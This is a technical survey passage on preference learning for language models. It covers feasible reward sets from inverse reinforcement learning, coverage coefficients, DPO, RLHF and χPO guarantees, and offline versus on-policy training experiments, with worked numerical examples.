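The total reward of a recorded trajectory is also linear in $r$, since it is the sum of the rewards for the actions in it, with later ones discounted. If a rater prefers trajectory $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$, the constraint is

$$r(\tau_2)-r(\tau_1)\le\epsilon_r .$$

A positive $\epsilon_r$ allows the preferred trajectory to score slightly lower, and a negative one requires it to score higher by a margin. Kim and colleagues use the same $\epsilon_r$ for every comparison. To combine comparisons with demonstrations, they keep only the rewards that satisfy both sets of constraints. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that different kinds of data may resolve different ambiguities, which is a reason to combine them.

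The table shows how the set changes for three responses whose scores lie between 0 and 1. The last column gives the proportion of all score combinations that remain feasible.

| Judgements | Score of B minus A | Score of A minus C | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 100% |
| B preferred to A and to C | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 33% |
| Also A preferred to C | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 17% |
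| The same order, with a margin of 0.1 between neighbours | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 9% |
| The same order without margins, plus a wrong label preferring C to B | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The judgements in the last row form a cycle, so no rewards can satisfy them all with a positive margin, just as no log-probabilities can. Without a margin, the constraints can still be satisfied, but only by giving all three responses the same score.

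### Constant rewards

A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration. It also satisfies every comparison unless $\epsilon_r$ is negative. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) present Ng and Russell's constraints as a linear programme with no objective and point out that a reward of zero solves it for any policy. Without a margin, these constraints always have a solution, unlike requirements on a policy, so a non-empty set is no evidence that the judgements are consistent.

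Kim and colleagues offer two ways to exclude constant rewards. The first is to choose, from the feasible set, the reward that gives the demonstrator the largest advantage over a poor policy, such as one that acts at random:

$$\max_{r}\ r\cdot(d_e-d_{\text{poor}})\quad\text{with } r \text{ in the feasible set}.$$

This is still a linear programme. A constant reward gives the two policies the same average, so its objective value is lower than that of any feasible reward that favours the demonstrator. The new objective only selects among feasible rewards, but this can add information that is not in the data. If the demonstrator always answers B and the poor policy chooses each of the three responses equally often, the selected reward is 1 for B and 0 for A and C. This ranks A and C as equal, although nobody has compared them.

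The second way is to require a margin. Raters can state how strongly they prefer one trajectory to another, and the constraint then requires a reward gap proportional to that strength. This removes constant rewards from the feasible set itself, but if the margin is too large, no reward function is feasible.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows that, in some tasks, adding a constant to the reward can change which policies are optimal while leaving all preference probabilities unchanged. If an episode can end early, for example, a constant bonus for each step favours long episodes. For a language model with a reward per token, the bonus would favour long responses, and comparisons between responses of equal length would not reveal this. Giving each complete response a single score avoids this problem.

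### What the set leaves undecided

In the second row of the table, raters prefer B to both A and C but have not compared A with C. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of the two comparisons would give A and C the same score, which looks as if raters had found them equally good. In the feasible set, either could be better by as much as 1. More generally, a developer can compare two policies by solving two linear programmes to find the smallest and largest differences in average reward that the set allows. If both differences have the same sign, the data determine which policy is better. Otherwise, the developer knows which comparison to collect next.

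A pessimistic method can also use the set to choose a policy that improves on the reference under every feasible reward. The earlier reference policy answers A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If B must score at least 0.1 above each of the others, always answering B raises the average reward by at least $0.5\times0.1+0.2\times0.1=0.07$, whichever feasible reward is correct. Moving A's probability to C instead could change the average by anything from −0.45 to 0.45. Without the margin, a constant reward would be feasible, so the guaranteed improvement from always answering B would be zero.

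Kim and colleagues select a single reward and do not optimise for the worst case. *MPO* (2025) describes a form of worst-case optimisation for language models, which trains one policy to maximise the lowest of several expected rewards, each from a reward model for a different set of preferences. But this covers only a few fitted reward models, and other rewards may explain the same data equally well.

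### The guarantees and their limits

In practice, neither the demonstrator's exact frequencies nor the transition probabilities are known. Kim and colleagues estimate both from $N$ recorded trajectories of $H$ steps and relax the flow constraints to allow for the error. (A language model would need only the first estimate, because its transitions are known.) They prove that, with probability at least $1-3\delta$, the demonstrator is within

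$$\epsilon_g+(1+B)\gamma^H+(1-\gamma^H)\left[\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}\log\tfrac1\delta}+B\sqrt{\tfrac{2|S||A|}{N}\log\tfrac2\delta}\right]$$

of the best competing policy under a reward from the estimated set. Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The competitors are policies that take each action at most $B$ times as often as the demonstrator does. The sampling error falls as $1/\sqrt N$, and the term with $\gamma^H$ is the cost of recording only the first $H$ steps.

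The guarantee is about the demonstrator's policy, so it does not show that the chosen reward is the true one, since even a constant reward satisfies it perfectly. The bound is also very loose. With the experiments' settings of ten states, two actions, $\gamma=0.95$, $H=20$ and $B=100$, the term $(1+B)\gamma^H$ alone is about 36, although average rewards can never differ by more than 2. Reducing that term to 0.01 would take trajectories of 180 steps. Even then, with $\delta=0.1$, reducing the largest sampling term to 0.1 would take about 120 million trajectories.

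The proof also has a gap, because it holds only for competitors that avoid actions missing from the demonstrations. The estimated set gives those actions a reward of zero. If the demonstrator always answers A, a reward of −1 for A and 0 for the unseen response B can satisfy the constraints, even though B is better under that reward. Scoring complete responses between 0 and 1 would rule out this case, but it would assume that unseen responses are the worst.

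*Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) also starts from the problem that nobody controls what an offline dataset covers. It redefines the feasible set to reflect what such data can determine.

For comparisons, Kim and colleagues bound how often a reward from the set violates the constraint on a new pair from the same source. With $N_q$ comparisons, the bound is $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2N_q)}$, or 3.9 per cent for 1,000 comparisons at 95 per cent confidence. However, the proof assumes the reward is fixed before anyone collects the data, and the method chooses it to fit those comparisons. If every comparison involves two responses that appear nowhere else, a reward can fit all of them and still rank half of new pairs wrongly. A valid bound for every reward in the set would also have to grow with the number of unknown scores.

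### Comparison with maximum likelihood

Kim and colleagues use an example with three actions to show that maximum likelihood can rank the wrong action first. Raters always prefer the third action to the second and the second to the first. The data contain many comparisons of the first and second actions, very few of the second and third, and none of the first and third. A Bradley–Terry fit with a limit on the overall size of the scores uses most of that range to separate the first two actions, and ranks the second highest. A pessimistic version makes the same mistake because it penalises the third action for having less data. The linear constraints treat every compared pair equally, however often it appears, so requiring a margin puts the third action first.

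The example depends on the size limit. Without it, the likelihood would keep rising as both gaps grew, and the fit would eventually rank the third action first. The linear constraints also depend on the rare labels being correct. If the single comparison of the last two actions were wrong, the constraints would rank the second action first, with no indication that the ranking was uncertain.

In the numerical experiments, the better action had a reward of 1.0 in every state and the worse one 0.9. The researchers did 200 runs at each sample size, drawing new transition probabilities at random for each run. They measured how far the optimal behaviour under the learned reward was from the true optimum.

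With demonstrations, the linear programme generally did better than a maximum-likelihood method, even though the demonstrator chose the better action only 52 per cent of the time. A smaller $\epsilon_g$ improved the results. Adding comparisons improved them further, and graded feedback helped more than simple choices. This advantage may not come from the grading, because the graded feedback always favoured the better option, while the simple choices followed the Bradley–Terry model and contained errors.

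With comparisons alone, the linear programme's error fell quickly as the data grew, while the error of pessimistic maximum likelihood fell more slowly. But the simulated raters in this test always chose the trajectory with the higher reward, whereas the likelihood method assumed Bradley–Terry noise. The rewards were so close together that Bradley–Terry raters would have chosen the better trajectory only about 54 per cent of the time. The linear programme required a margin of 0.01 on every pair, so a few dozen labels from such raters would probably have left no feasible reward.

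Slack can restore feasibility, but if all comparisons share a single tolerance, one bad label can loosen every constraint. Suppose B's true score is 1 and C's is 0, but a label prefers C. The true reward then stays in the set only if $\epsilon_r$ is at least 1. If scores lie between 0 and 1, any reward function satisfies every comparison at that tolerance, so the other labels rule nothing out. Separate slack for each pair would limit this effect. A likelihood handles such errors more naturally, because under it a minority of contrary labels is evidence that the gap between the two scores is small.

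### Several imperfect demonstrators and a language-model test

No published work appears to use a feasible reward set to align a language model with human preferences. One obstacle is the number of samples needed to estimate the set, which Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) prove can grow with the square of the number of states in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If each possible text is a state, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion states after two tokens. A developer could instead describe responses by a fixed list of features, as Latham and Moharrami do, and search for the feature weights. The constraints would remain linear, and a list of 768 features would give 768 unknown weights, which is few for a linear programme.

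The closest attempt is *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2024 framework. It combines several demonstrators, each with a declared limit on how far from optimal they are. Each new demonstrator either shrinks the set of consistent reward functions or leaves it unchanged. Suppose one demonstrator chooses the right one of two actions 95 per cent of the time, with a declared limit of 0.05, and a hundred others always choose the wrong one, with a limit of 1. A likelihood that gives them all similar weight would favour the wrong action. Under the constraints, the wrong action can be better by at most 0.053, because of the first demonstrator's limit. The other hundred limits exclude nothing. This works only if the developer knows which demonstrators to trust. When the limits are unknown, the 2026 paper treats them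 as settings to tune.

Their first experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, and each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the truly optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. The shortfall barely changed with a likelihood-based method, falling from 0.564 to 0.550.

The second experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score solutions to synthetic arithmetic problems. Each solution was a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Five artificial demonstrators each knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. A network has too many parameters for an exact linear programme, so Kim and colleagues replaced the constraints with penalties and trained a single scoring model, which produced one reward function instead of a set.

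The experiment measured how often the scoring model ranked a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool name. The rate rose from 63.7 per cent with one demonstrator to 75.2 per cent with all five, while the likelihood-based method averaged 32.3 per cent. Part of the new method's advantage may come from an extra training input, a poor solution in which every tool was "unknown". The experiment used no human preferences and did not train a policy on the scores.

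## What a fixed dataset cannot settle, and what new samples add

Several reward functions can fit every recorded judgement and still differ on responses that nobody compared. How much this matters for a trained model depends on how often the model gives such responses. Coverage describes how well the recorded responses match those a policy produces. Most theoretical results on when offline training works and what new data add depend on coverage.

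### A response that nobody compared

Suppose a prompt has a fourth possible response, D, besides A, B and C. The best recorded response has a true score of 1, and D, which never appears in the data, could have a score of 2 or 0. The recorded comparisons are equally likely in both cases, so an offline method returns the same policy in both. If that policy gives D with probability $p$, its average score is at least $1-p$ below the best possible when D scores 2, and at least $p$ below it when D scores 0. In at least one of the two cases, the policy therefore falls short by at least one half, whatever the algorithm and however many comparisons of A, B and C it has.

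An assumption about how scores generalise can remove this ambiguity. Suppose that a response earns one point for citing sources and one for a clear structure. A only cites sources, B only has a clear structure, C has neither quality and D has both. If the dataset compares only A, B and C, those comparisons determine the value of each quality, and therefore D's score of 2. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that with linear scores like these, DPO can raise the probability of an unseen best response while lowering that of every recorded one. If all four responses start at a probability of 0.25 and $\beta=1$, D rises to 0.53, A and B fall to 0.20 and C falls to 0.07. A fall in the probability of preferred responses is therefore not always a defect. But if the two qualities clash in D and make it a bad response, the same calculation still raises its probability,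 and the data contain no evidence of the error.

### Three measures of coverage

Theorists usually assume that the compared responses come from the reference policy. Coverage then depends on the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the probability that a policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ divided by the probability that the reference policy does.

Global coverage requires that this ratio not exceed some constant for any policy or response. A policy could give the rarest response every time, so the constant must be at least 1 divided by that response's reference probability. With reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C, the smallest possible constant is 5. For the 100-token responses considered earlier, it is at least about $10^{470}$, so a language model satisfies the condition only formally.

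Partial coverage sets a limit on the ratio only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference. For A, B and C, the ratio cannot exceed about 2 within 0.1 nats. Single-policy concentrability asks only that the data cover one good policy, the one against which theorists compare the trained model. Its usual coefficient is

$$\kappa(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y\frac{\pi(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big],$$

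which is 1 for the reference policy and larger for any other.

The coefficient $\kappa(\pi)$ limits how much errors in a learned score can distort a policy's estimated margin over the reference policy. Let $e(y)$ be the error in the score of response $y$, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of that error over the reference policy's responses to a prompt. The error in the estimated margin is the average of $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}-1)\,e$ over those responses. The factor in brackets has mean zero and mean square $\kappa(\pi)-1$. Because its mean is zero, any constant added to the scores cancels. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in the margin is therefore at most $s\sqrt{\kappa(\pi)-1}$.

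| Policy | KL from reference (nats) | $\kappa$ | Largest error in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A 0.2, B 0.48, C 0.32 | 0.19 | 1.36 | 0.6 *s* |
| Always B | 1.20 | 3.33 | 1.5 *s* |
| Always C | 1.61 | 5 | 2 *s* |
| 1% on a response with reference probability 10⁻⁶, otherwise like the reference | 0.08 | 101 | 10 *s* |

Apart from the reference itself, the last policy in the table is the closest to the reference in KL divergence, but it has the worst coverage. The reference policy almost never produces the rare response, so a score could be wrong by a full unit on that response while $s$ is only 0.001. The policy's margin would then be wrong by about 0.01, ten times $s$.

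### How DPO can leave the reference policy

Song and colleagues use coverage to separate DPO from RLHF. They assume Bradley–Terry preferences and bounded true scores. They also assume, generously, that DPO learns a policy whose implied scores, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt, are accurate on average over the reference policy's responses. Even so, some policies that meet this condition have infinite KL divergence from the reference.

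Their example has three responses, of which the reference policy produces only two. Lowering the optimal policy's implied scores for those two by 0.01 gives a policy that is still accurate to within 0.01 on everything in the data. At $\beta=0.1$, however, the change multiplies both probabilities by $e^{-0.1}\approx0.905$, and the remaining 9.5 per cent must go to the third response. The reference policy never gives that response, so the divergence is infinite. The DPO loss does not penalise this, because it contains only the probabilities of recorded responses.

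A language model gives every text some probability, so the policy's divergence from the reference would be finite. But if the third response has a reference probability of $10^{-44}$, it still adds about 9 nats to that divergence. The result shows that such a policy can have a low DPO loss, but not that training would produce it.

RLHF samples from the policy during training, so its KL penalty applies to what the policy produces. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the RLHF optimum has a KL divergence of at most $2R'/\beta$ nats from the reference. Song and colleagues prove that RLHF's loss in the true objective is then at most proportional to the error in the scores times the constant for partial coverage. For DPO, their bound uses the constant for global coverage, and their counterexample shows that partial coverage is not enough.

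The separation depends on $R'$, the limit on reward scores. Without a limit, a reward model could overrate an unseen response so much that RLHF would fail in the same way, although developers commonly clip or normalise rewards. RLHF's guarantee is also weak at realistic settings. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the limit on KL divergence from the reference policy is 20 nats. This allows a policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of $2\times10^{-9}$, so the constant for partial coverage is at least 500 million.

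Song and colleagues propose giving DPO the same protection by minimising its loss subject to the divergence limit of $2R'/\beta$ nats. Because $R'$ is normally unknown, their method, HyPO, instead penalises divergence with a fixed multiplier. It estimates the divergence from new responses sampled from the current policy, which need no labels or scores. In a summarisation test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO ended 49 nats from the reference, compared with 69 for DPO, and had a higher win rate.

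### χPO and pessimism

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show that an offline method can do better without any sampling. Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Where the DPO loss contains $\log z$, with $z=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, χPO uses

$$\phi(z)=z+\log z .$$

It also clips the difference between the two responses' terms, so that extreme ratios cannot dominate the loss.

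The new term comes from adding the χ² divergence, which equals $\tfrac12(\kappa(\pi)-1)$, to the RLHF objective as a second penalty. At the new optimum, a response's reward equals $\beta\phi(z)$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so the constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, as it does in DPO. The KL penalty is still needed because the χ² penalty alone can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the formula fails for those responses.

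A pessimistic method judges each policy by the lowest value that the data leave plausible. The χ² penalty does this because, for any positive $\beta$, the error bound $s\sqrt{\kappa-1}$ is at most $\tfrac{\beta}{2}(\kappa-1)+\tfrac{s^2}{2\beta}$. Therefore

$$\text{true margin}\ \ge\ \text{estimated margin}-\beta\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\frac{s^2}{2\beta}.$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so maximising the estimated reward minus the χ² penalty finds the policy with the best guaranteed margin. KL divergence provides no comparable bound, as the last row of the table illustrates.

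Suppose a response has a reference probability of one in a million and its learned score is 1 higher than every other response's. At $\beta=0.05$, a common setting for DPO, the Gibbs policy multiplies its odds by $e^{20}$ and produces it 99.8 per cent of the time. Under the χPO objective, no response's probability can grow by a factor of more than $1+1/\beta=21$, so this response's probability stays below 21 in a million. This limit protects against a mistaken high score, but if the score is correct, χPO rarely produces the best response, and only new data could have shown that it was safe to choose.

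For any policy $\pi^*$ chosen for comparison, Huang and colleagues prove that χPO's average reward falls short by at most a constant times

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa(\pi^*)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, true scores lie between 0 and $R$, $V$ limits the differences between implied scores, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can represent. The data need to cover only $\pi^*$ well. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the model can represent the optimum of the penalised objective. Achieving this bound also requires a value of $\beta$ that depends on $\kappa(\pi^*)$, which the developer doesn't know. A choice of $\beta$ that doesn't use $\kappa(\pi^*)$ replaces $\sqrt{\kappa(\pi^*)}$ with $\kappa(\pi^*)$ in the bound. If preferences can contain cycles, no algorithm can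 offer a guarantee that depends on the coverage of a single policy.

A larger $\beta$ would also make DPO more cautious, but it can keep the policy too close to the reference. In one of the paper's constructions, DPO overfits unless $\beta$ is at least about $1/(2\log n)$, which is already large enough to cause this problem. DPO's error therefore shrinks only as $1/\log n$, while χPO's shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. Adding a term that imitates responses from the reference policy, a popular remedy for DPO, fails on the same construction.

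In a preliminary summarisation test, χPO and DPO were indistinguishable after one pass through the data at $\beta=0.05$, with win rates of about 56 per cent. After four passes at $\beta=0.005$, χPO's win rate was 51.6 per cent and DPO's was 0.5 per cent. χPO's change to DPO mainly protects against overtraining and weak regularisation.

### When a model is too simple for its task

Even with unlimited data with good coverage, RLHF and DPO can reach different policies if a network can't represent what it has to learn. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows which method performs better in each case, measured by the RLHF objective with the true scores.

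In an invented example, the reference policy gives response A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. Their true scores are 0, 4 and −2, and $\beta=1$. A limited model can't distinguish B from C, so a limited reward model has to give them the same score and a limited policy has to give them equal probabilities.

| Which model is limited | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.65 | 2.65 |
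| Policy only | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Reward model only | 0.55 | 2.65 |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.55 |

When the policy is limited but the reward model is accurate, RLHF uses the average score of B and C, which is 1, and multiplies their odds against A by $e\approx2.72$. DPO instead fits the average rate at which raters choose B or C over A. They choose B 98 per cent of the time and C 12 per cent, an average of 55 per cent, so DPO multiplies the odds by only 1.23. B's large advantage counts for too little because a probability cannot exceed 1. When the reward model is limited instead, RLHF fits the same 55 per cent and makes the same error, while DPO with an unrestricted policy separates B from C.

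Shi and colleagues prove the general versions of these results. They also show that when only the policy is limited, new comparisons sampled from the current policy do not always close the gap between DPO and RLHF. When the reward model and the policy have the same limits, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, but online DPO can outperform both. When the limits differ, either RLHF or offline DPO may perform better.

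They argue that the policy is usually more limited than the reward model. A reward model only has to score finished responses, whereas the probability of each token in an optimal policy depends on the value of everything that could follow it. They extend this argument to limited data with a task that has two-token answers, where only $k$ of the $d$ features of the first token affect the reward. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model trained to prefer sparse solutions has an error of at most about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$ because the values it must learn are not sparse. These bounds favour reward modelling only while $n$ is below about $d^2/(k\log d)$, which is roughly 18,000 comparisons for $d=768$ and $k=5$, ignoring constants. With more data, the bounds no longer separate the two methods.

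### Sampling from the current policy

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a form of DPO that collects new comparisons in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of responses, an oracle labels them according to the true preferences, and DPO fits a new policy to the labelled pairs. The reference policy in the loss never changes.

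Each update improves the data for the next one. If a good response has a reference probability of 0.01, it appears about twice in the first 100 comparisons. If the first update raises its probability to 0.3, it appears about 60 times in the next 100.

Let $C$ be a worst-case coverage coefficient for the target policy, $\epsilon$ the tolerated error in the policy's parameters and $R$ a limit on their size. In the worst case, an offline learner needs on the order of $C/\epsilon^2$ comparisons. On-policy DPO needs on the order of $C\log(R/\epsilon)$ or $R^2/\epsilon^2$, whichever is larger. With $C=1{,}000$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $R=3$, these formulas give 100,000 comparisons for the offline learner and about 3,400 for on-policy DPO. These figures ignore constants and some logarithmic factors. The constants are large, since the condition on batch size contains a factor of about 2,800 even in the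 favourable case where true scores are bounded. The theory also assumes that scores are linear in fixed features and that the target policy's responses vary in every direction of the feature space.

On-policy sampling still needs initial coverage, because the first batch has to contain on the order of $C$ comparisons. Kim and colleagues show that two rounds can be enough, with a number of comparisons that doesn't depend on $C$. They take half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed set of prompts and responses chosen to cover all directions of the feature space. This method requires solving a separate design problem for each prompt.

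All of these results require correct labels in every round. Kim and colleagues note that if the oracle is wrong, the policy converges to the oracle's preferences. A reward model fitted once to old comparisons is an oracle of this kind. Learning directly from its scores avoids the noise in individual human choices, so training can converge faster, but it also reproduces the reward model's mistakes.

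### Finding the best response is easier than finding the best policy

The offline lower bound seems to conflict with a result in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, where the expected loss of ordinary offline RLHF falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. Reaching a loss of $\epsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $\log(1/\epsilon)$ comparisons. When each round's comparisons come from the current policy, the total loss over all rounds stays bounded. "Greedy" means that the method optimises the current reward estimate with the usual KL penalty and no bonus for exploration or caution.

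The difference comes from how loss is measured. Temperature-zero regret is the gap in true reward between the best response and the one the learned reward ranks highest. It is zero once the learned reward ranks the best response first, even if every other score is still inaccurate. The KL-regularised measure compares the full policy with the RLHF optimum, and existing upper bounds on it for offline learning shrink only as $1/n$.

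The proof needs three conditions. The reward class must contain the true reward. It must be compact, which roughly means that a finite list of reward functions can closely approximate every function in the class. Under every reward function in the class, the best response must beat all others by at least some fixed margin. The search covers only responses the reference policy can produce.

An exponential rate does not make rare responses easy to learn, because the constant in the exponent depends on coverage. Suppose two candidate rewards differ only on one response, which has a reference probability of 0.001 and scores 1 higher than the others under one reward and 1 lower under the other. Fewer than one comparison in 500 can distinguish the two rewards, so their average losses differ by only about 0.0009. The exponent contains the square of this difference, and with scores between −1 and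 1, the bound starts to fall noticeably only after about a billion comparisons, although a few thousand would probably be enough in practice.

The result is useful for a system that always returns the response with the highest learned reward. It is less help in keeping average harm below a limit. When responses are sampled from a policy, average harm depends on the probability of every response, so a model that ranks the best response first can still give unsafe ones too often.

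### Retraining on a model's own responses

Kim and colleagues keep the original reference policy throughout. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the policy can represent the target, the source of the pairs then affects how fast DPO learns but not where it ends up with unlimited labels. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study what happens when developers also update the reference policy, or when preferences contain cycles. They analyse IPO for a single prompt with unlimited labels, where each round has an exact formula:

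$$\pi_{t+1}(i)\ \propto\ \pi_t(i)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)^{1-\alpha}\,e^{w_i/\beta}.$$

Here $w_i$ is how often raters prefer response $i$ to a response from the current sampling mix. A share $\lambda$ of that mix comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. At $\alpha=0$, training always uses the original reference policy, and at $\alpha=1$, each new policy becomes the next reference.

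Suppose there are two responses, equally likely under the reference policy, and raters prefer the first 75 per cent of the time. The difference between $w_1$ and $w_2$ is then 0.25, whatever the sampling mix. At $\beta=1$, the probability of the first response changes as follows:

| After round | α = 0 | α = 0.9 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| 2 | 56% | 62% | 62% |
| 5 | 56% | 74% | 78% |
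| 10 | 56% | 84% | 92% |
| Limit | 56% | 92% | 100% |

Raters' preferences stay the same throughout, but repeatedly updating the reference has the same effect as lowering $\beta$. If a requirement capped the first response's probability at 60 per cent, the policy would satisfy it after one round and violate it after two unless $\alpha$ was zero or small. Chen and colleagues prove that at $\alpha=1$, the policy collapses onto the top response whenever preferences have a sufficiently consistent order, as Bradley–Terry preferences with distinct scores do. For smaller $\alpha$, the policy comes arbitrarily close to collapse as $\lambda/\big(\beta(1-\alpha)\big)$ grows.

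Kim and colleagues describe the same effect when a fixed reward model supplies the scores. If each round measures divergence from the previous policy, $K$ rounds reweight the original policy by $e^{Kr/\beta}$. Any error in the learned reward is also multiplied by $K$ in the exponent. They recommend measuring divergence from the original policy, or subtracting the reward that earlier rounds incorporated into the policy.

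Preference cycles cause oscillation instead. Suppose that raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 75 per cent of the time, and the reference policy and the fixed source are both uniform. The uniform policy is then an equilibrium, but a policy that starts near it oscillates without settling if

$$\alpha^2+\frac{\lambda^2}{48\,\beta^2}>1 .$$

At $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0$, training oscillates when more than about 69 per cent of the sampled responses come from the current policy. A separate theorem guarantees that it converges from any starting point when that share is below about 46 per cent. At $\alpha=1$, any share above zero causes oscillation. Keeping the original reference and mixing in responses from a fixed source therefore both help stabilise training.

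Chen and colleagues also ran the formula on preference tables built from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Larger values of $\alpha$ and $\lambda/\beta$ produced stronger oscillation in the 118 tables with cycles and less varied policies in the 4,924 tables with a consistent order. These runs did not train a language model. The cycles are partly artificial because each pair in a table was compared on a randomly chosen quality.

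### Where the data can certify a constraint

The error bound that justifies χPO's penalty also applies to a learned safety score. If a requirement is a margin over the reference policy, the true margin is at least the estimated one minus $s\sqrt{\kappa(\pi)-1}$. For example, the policy with probabilities of 0.2, 0.48 and 0.32 has an estimated margin of 0.3, so with $s=0.05$ its true margin is at least 0.27. To guarantee 0.3, the developer needs a policy with a higher estimated margin, better coverage or more accurate scores. The confidence bounds for linear scores work the same way but calculate the error from the features of the compared responses.

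A limit on the rate of unsafe answers allows a simpler test. Suppose that 98 per cent of a policy's answers resemble recorded ones, and that at most 3 per cent of those are unsafe. Even if the other 2 per cent are all unsafe, the total rate is at most $0.98\times0.03+0.02$, or 4.9 per cent, so the policy meets a 5 per cent limit. If only 96 per cent of its answers resemble recorded ones, the upper bound is 6.9 per cent, and the existing judgements cannot show whether the policy meets the limit.

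Showing that no policy meets a requirement takes much better data coverage than showing that one does. Good data on the responses of a single feasible policy are enough to prove feasibility, but the separating weights that prove infeasibility must also hold for unseen responses. In the example with D, no policy can reach an average score of 1.5 using only the recorded responses, but one can if D scores 2. Offline data can therefore show that no policy limited to recorded responses is feasible, but ruling out all policies requires an assumption about the unrecorded responses.

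New samples and new labels address different parts of this problem.

| New data | What a developer can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Responses from the trained policy, without scores | Its divergence from the reference, and how often it gives responses unlike the recorded ones | Whether people like those responses |
| The same responses, scored by the old reward model | The policy's average learned score, and whether a multiplier needs correcting | Whether the scores are right where the old comparisons are sparse |
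| The same responses, labelled by people | Errors in the learned score on responses that the policy actually gives | The quality of responses that the policy still never gives |

In the example with D, a million samples scored by the old reward model would show how often the policy gives D, but not whether D's true score is 2 or 0. If raters compare D with the best recorded response, they prefer D 73 per cent of the time if its true score is 2 and 27 per cent of the time if it is 0, so the majority preference in 25 comparisons identifies the true score more than 99 per cent of the time.

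## Offline, iterative and online training compared in experiments

In experiments, training on samples from the current policy has usually produced better models than offline training, even when those samples bring no new labels and so cannot correct a reward model's mistakes. By the end of 2024, academic, industrial and open-source comparisons had found that online methods such as PPO and online DPO beat offline DPO. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) reviews these studies, which disagree about the cause. Tang and colleagues concluded that samples from the current policy are valuable in themselves. Shusheng Xu and colleagues argued that offline training is a harder optimisation problem, but they compared DPO with PPO, so the optimiser changed along with the data. Fahim Tajwar and colleagues stressed cases in which the highest-scoring responses lie outside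 the recorded data. Weak baselines may also explain part of the early gap, since Swamy and colleagues tuned offline DPO extensively and got much higher scores from it than earlier papers had reported.

### How often the sampling model needs refreshing

Lanchantin and colleagues varied the number of updates between refreshes of the sampling model, starting every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For chat, they used 1,000 user prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and for mathematics, they used problems from the NuminaMath dataset.

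For each prompt, the sampling model generated several responses. In chat, DPO training used the two responses that a fixed reward model scored highest and lowest. In mathematics, it used a random correct response and a random incorrect one, and excluded problems whose responses were all correct or all incorrect. GRPO training used all the responses.

The offline run also used the model's own responses, scored in the same way, but the model generated all of them before training. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of fresh samples. It is weaker evidence about the usual offline setting, where DPO trains on old human judgements of other models' responses.

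| Method | Updates between refreshes | Math500 (%) | NuminaMath (%) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | no refresh | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
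| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

GPT-4o judged the chat results in the table. An older GPT-4 judge gave online DPO a similar advantage over offline DPO.

In mathematics, a refresh every 100 updates preserved the whole gain from online training. The average score on the two tests in the table and a third, AMC23, was 39.6 per cent with offline DPO, 43.7 with online DPO and 44.4 with a refresh every 100 updates. The differences among the online and semi-online runs are within measurement error, so more frequent refreshes had no clear benefit.

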